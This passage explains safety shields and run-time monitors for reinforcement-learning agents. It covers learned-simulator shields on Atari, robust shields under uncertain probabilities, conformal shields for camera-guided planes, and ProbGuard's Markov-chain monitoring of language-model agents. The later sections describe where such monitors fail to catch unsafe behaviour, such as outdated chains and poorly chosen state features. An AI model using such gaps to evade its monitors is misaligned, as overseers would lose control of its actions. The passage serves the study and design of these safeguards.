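The argument fails with a deadline of 100 steps. If p is tiny, the robot will probably not reach the goal in time from either room, so the wrong choice barely lowers its chance of success. If p is large enough for the choice to matter, the algorithm can learn which door leads where in a reasonable number of steps.

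The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every MDP of a given size. An algorithm may still learn well on a particular MDP, and extra information can make a guarantee possible. For example, a designer who knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01 can work out how long the robot has to wait in each room.

### What a single run can show

A run-time monitor reads the labels of one run and updates the state of the formula's automaton. It can refute a safety formula such as G ¬crash as soon as it detects a bad prefix, but it can't confirm the formula while the run continues. It can confirm F goal once the agent reaches the goal, but until then it can't refute the formula because the agent may still reach the goal later.

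A monitor can't refute a probability bound strictly between 0 and 1 from a single run. A robot with a 5% chance of crashing may crash on that run, and one with a 50% chance may not. A single run can refute only bounds of 0 or 1. For example, one crash shows that the robot's crash probability is above 0, which refutes P≤0(F crash) for its policy.

A monitor can do more if it also predicts what the agent will do next. In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) do this without a model from the designer. They train a neural network to imitate the environment and use it to simulate the agent's future. The constraint is P≥0.9(G≤30 safe), which requires at least a 90% chance of staying safe for the next 30 steps.

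When the agent proposes an action, the shield simulates 512 futures that begin with this action and then follow the agent's current policy. Each simulation covers 15 steps, and a second learned function estimates the danger after that. If at least 99% of the simulated futures are safe, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations takes over. The 9 percentage points above the required 90% allow for errors in the estimate.

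This check uses the fixed-policy reading, so the same action in the same state may pass for a careful agent and fail for a reckless one. Earlier shields instead checked whether the agent could stay safe by acting as cautiously as possible from then on. The simulation is somewhat pessimistic because it follows the agent's own policy even where the backup policy would take over.

With an exact simulator, 512 simulations would keep the estimate within the margin of 0.09 with 99.95% confidence. For a learned simulator, Goodall and Belardinelli prove a weaker result that requires four times as many simulations for the same confidence, so 512 give only about 75%. The simulator's error in each state must also be at most ε/n, where ε is the margin and n is the number of steps ahead, so doubling n halves the allowed error. For a margin of 0.09 and 30 steps, the error can be at most 0.003.

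They tested the shield on five Atari games with 10 million steps of training each. In KungFuMaster, violations during training fell from 427,476 to 10,936 compared with the same agent without a shield. In Seaquest they fell from 73,641 to 40,147, while the best score rose from 4,860 to 145,550. In Enduro they fell only from 167,933 to 132,147, and an unshielded agent using a different learning algorithm had fewer, 108,000. Each agent was trained only once per game, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The shield also has to learn from scratch and offers little protection early in training.

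Goodall and Belardinelli's later method, RECREG, computes the estimate as if the backup policy takes over after the proposed action, so updating the task policy doesn't invalidate the estimate.

### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

A shield that relies on estimated probabilities may allow too much risk. Suppose the delivery robot's designer tries "fast" 1,000 times and counts 85 crashes, giving an estimate of 0.085, although the true crash probability is 0.1. A shield for the 5% limit would then allow the robot to pick "fast" with probability up to 0.59. At that maximum, the robot would crash with probability 0.059.

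A robust shield replaces each estimate with a range. For 85 crashes in 1,000 attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval goes up to about 0.104. A shield that uses this upper bound allows "fast" with probability up to 0.48, which gives a true crash probability of 0.048.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* combines such ranges with a risk budget that the agent divides among the possible next states. The shield assumes that an opponent picks the worst probabilities within the ranges at every step. If the ranges contain the true probabilities, every policy that obeys the shield meets the limit in the real MDP. As data grows, the ranges shrink and the best reward under the shield approaches the best any safe policy could achieve, apart from errors in the computation.

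Data alone can't prove that an outcome is impossible. After 1,000 attempts at "slow" without a crash, the crash probability could still be as high as about 0.004. The designer needs to know which transitions exist or assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. With a minimum of 0.01, for example, the designer can rule out further outcomes once the lower limits on the observed outcomes' probabilities add up to more than 0.99.

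The paper tests the shield on a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. Shields built as if the estimates were exact often failed the required safety level when data was scarce. The robust shields met it whenever they could be built, but in a slippery version of Pac-Man they couldn't be built from small samples, because the ranges were too wide for any policy to be provably safe. The proof is much stronger evidence than the safety measurements, because each measurement used only 15 episodes, and even 15 episodes without a violation show only that the violation rate is below 18% at 95% confidence.

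This shield needs its data before the agent starts to train. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a fixed dataset and never let the agent explore. They build ranges that contain the true probabilities with high confidence and use them to restrict how an existing policy may be improved. In most of their experiments, this prevented unsafe policies and improved the results, especially with little data. But like the δ-shield, their shield ignores past risks, so it doesn't limit the total risk of a run.

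Brorholt and colleagues instead collect the data while the agent learns. They assume the transition graph is known. By default, they recompute the shield after every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows an action if the agent can still stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action qualifies, it allows the safest ones. During training, the agent takes a random action 5% of the time, even if the shield would block it, because otherwise the agent might never learn that an unfamiliar action is safe.

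The paper compares three ways of estimating the probabilities. Only the one based on Hoeffding's inequality guarantees its ranges for a finite amount of data, but it sometimes needed more data than the agent collected. The default method updates its ranges faster but has no such guarantee.

In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk of an accident at each of 100 steps. Without a shield, the trained agent had an accident in 40.1% of episodes. A shield with a 75-step look-ahead made no difference, because the risk over 75 steps was acceptable. A 100-step look-ahead kept the agent on the safe road and prevented all accidents. In another environment, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, extending the look-ahead from 6 to 200 steps cut unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24.

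Updating the shield more often didn't always help. In an aircraft task, 12.9% of episodes had unsafe outcomes when the shield was recomputed every 250 episodes, compared with 7.0% when it was recomputed every 2,000. Brorholt and colleagues observe that a cautious shield can keep the agent on a familiar but imperfect route, because the shield treats less explored routes as dangerous even though they may be safer.

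### When the agent misreads its surroundings

Even a shield with exact probabilities can fail if it receives the wrong state. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, study a plane that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. Their neural network outputs a set of possible positions instead of a single one. Conformal prediction uses separate labelled images to make this set large enough to contain the true position with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it would be allowed at every position in the set.

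For a plane with perfect perception, they prove a limit on the total risk. If the shield allows only actions with a risk of at most λ, the probability of an accident within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ,

provided that the plane starts in a safe state and always has an allowed action. This bound grows quickly. With λ = 0.1, the strictest value in their experiments, it is 0.96 after 30 steps.

They prove no such bound for a plane that can misread its position. One difficulty is that the 95% applies to images like those used to set up the method, while a shielded plane visits different positions and so sees different images. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the shielded plane and repeating the process, but leave this for future work.

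In their simulation, a small robot stood in for the plane, and the network had to distinguish 15 positions. The new shield generally led to fewer failures than one that relied on a single estimate. But larger sets often left no action that was safe in all the positions, so the robot got stuck. This was rare at the 95% level, where the robot completed more missions than with the single-estimate shield. At 99% and above, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer. Getting stuck may be acceptable for a plane on a taxiway, because it can stop and wait for a human, which a plane in the air cannot do.

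### Markov chains learned from language-model agents

An agent built on a language model has no readily available MDP, and its policy may depend on everything in its conversation so far. Some researchers therefore record its runs and fit a Markov chain to them. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025, first released as Pro2Guard) describes each moment of a run by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and counts how often one combination of facts follows another. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of those cases, so the chain gives this transition a probability of about 0.17.

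While the agent works, PRISM computes the probability of G ¬unsafe from the current state of the chain. If this probability is below a threshold such as 0.9, ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt or stops the agent. In simulated household tasks, the warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as before. The strictest version, which stopped the agent, reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

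Wang and colleagues also tested the method on a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. In all seven scenarios, the warning came before the violation, in one case by 15.84 seconds at a threshold that caused no false alarms. In another scenario, the two lower thresholds gave 0.01 seconds of warning, too little to act on. The team based the chains on 30 runs per scenario, far fewer than a formal guarantee would require.

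The choice of facts matters as much as the number of runs. Suppose the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A chain that records only "stove on" and "agent outside" makes the same predictions in the first minute as in the ninth, so they will be wrong for both. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) therefore tests a fitted chain against the data by comparing how long the chain and the real agent take to succeed. It found no significant difference for any of seven agent frameworks. But a chain can match the agent's time to success and still be wrong about what happens along the way, so a safety constraint needs a separate test.

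The probabilities in a learned chain also combine what the agent tends to do with what tends to happen as a result, and the counts don't separate the two. The delivery robot that tosses a coin and the one-button robot would produce the same chain, so the chain doesn't show that only the delivery robot has a safe action.

For the same reason, the chain can't predict how a different agent would behave in the same environment, or the same agent after an update. Even a warning from ProbGuard changes the agent's behaviour, but Wang and colleagues don't update the chain while the agent runs, so it still describes how the agent would have behaved without the warning. To find out whether the warning has made the agent safe enough, the owner would have to record new runs with the monitor switched on.
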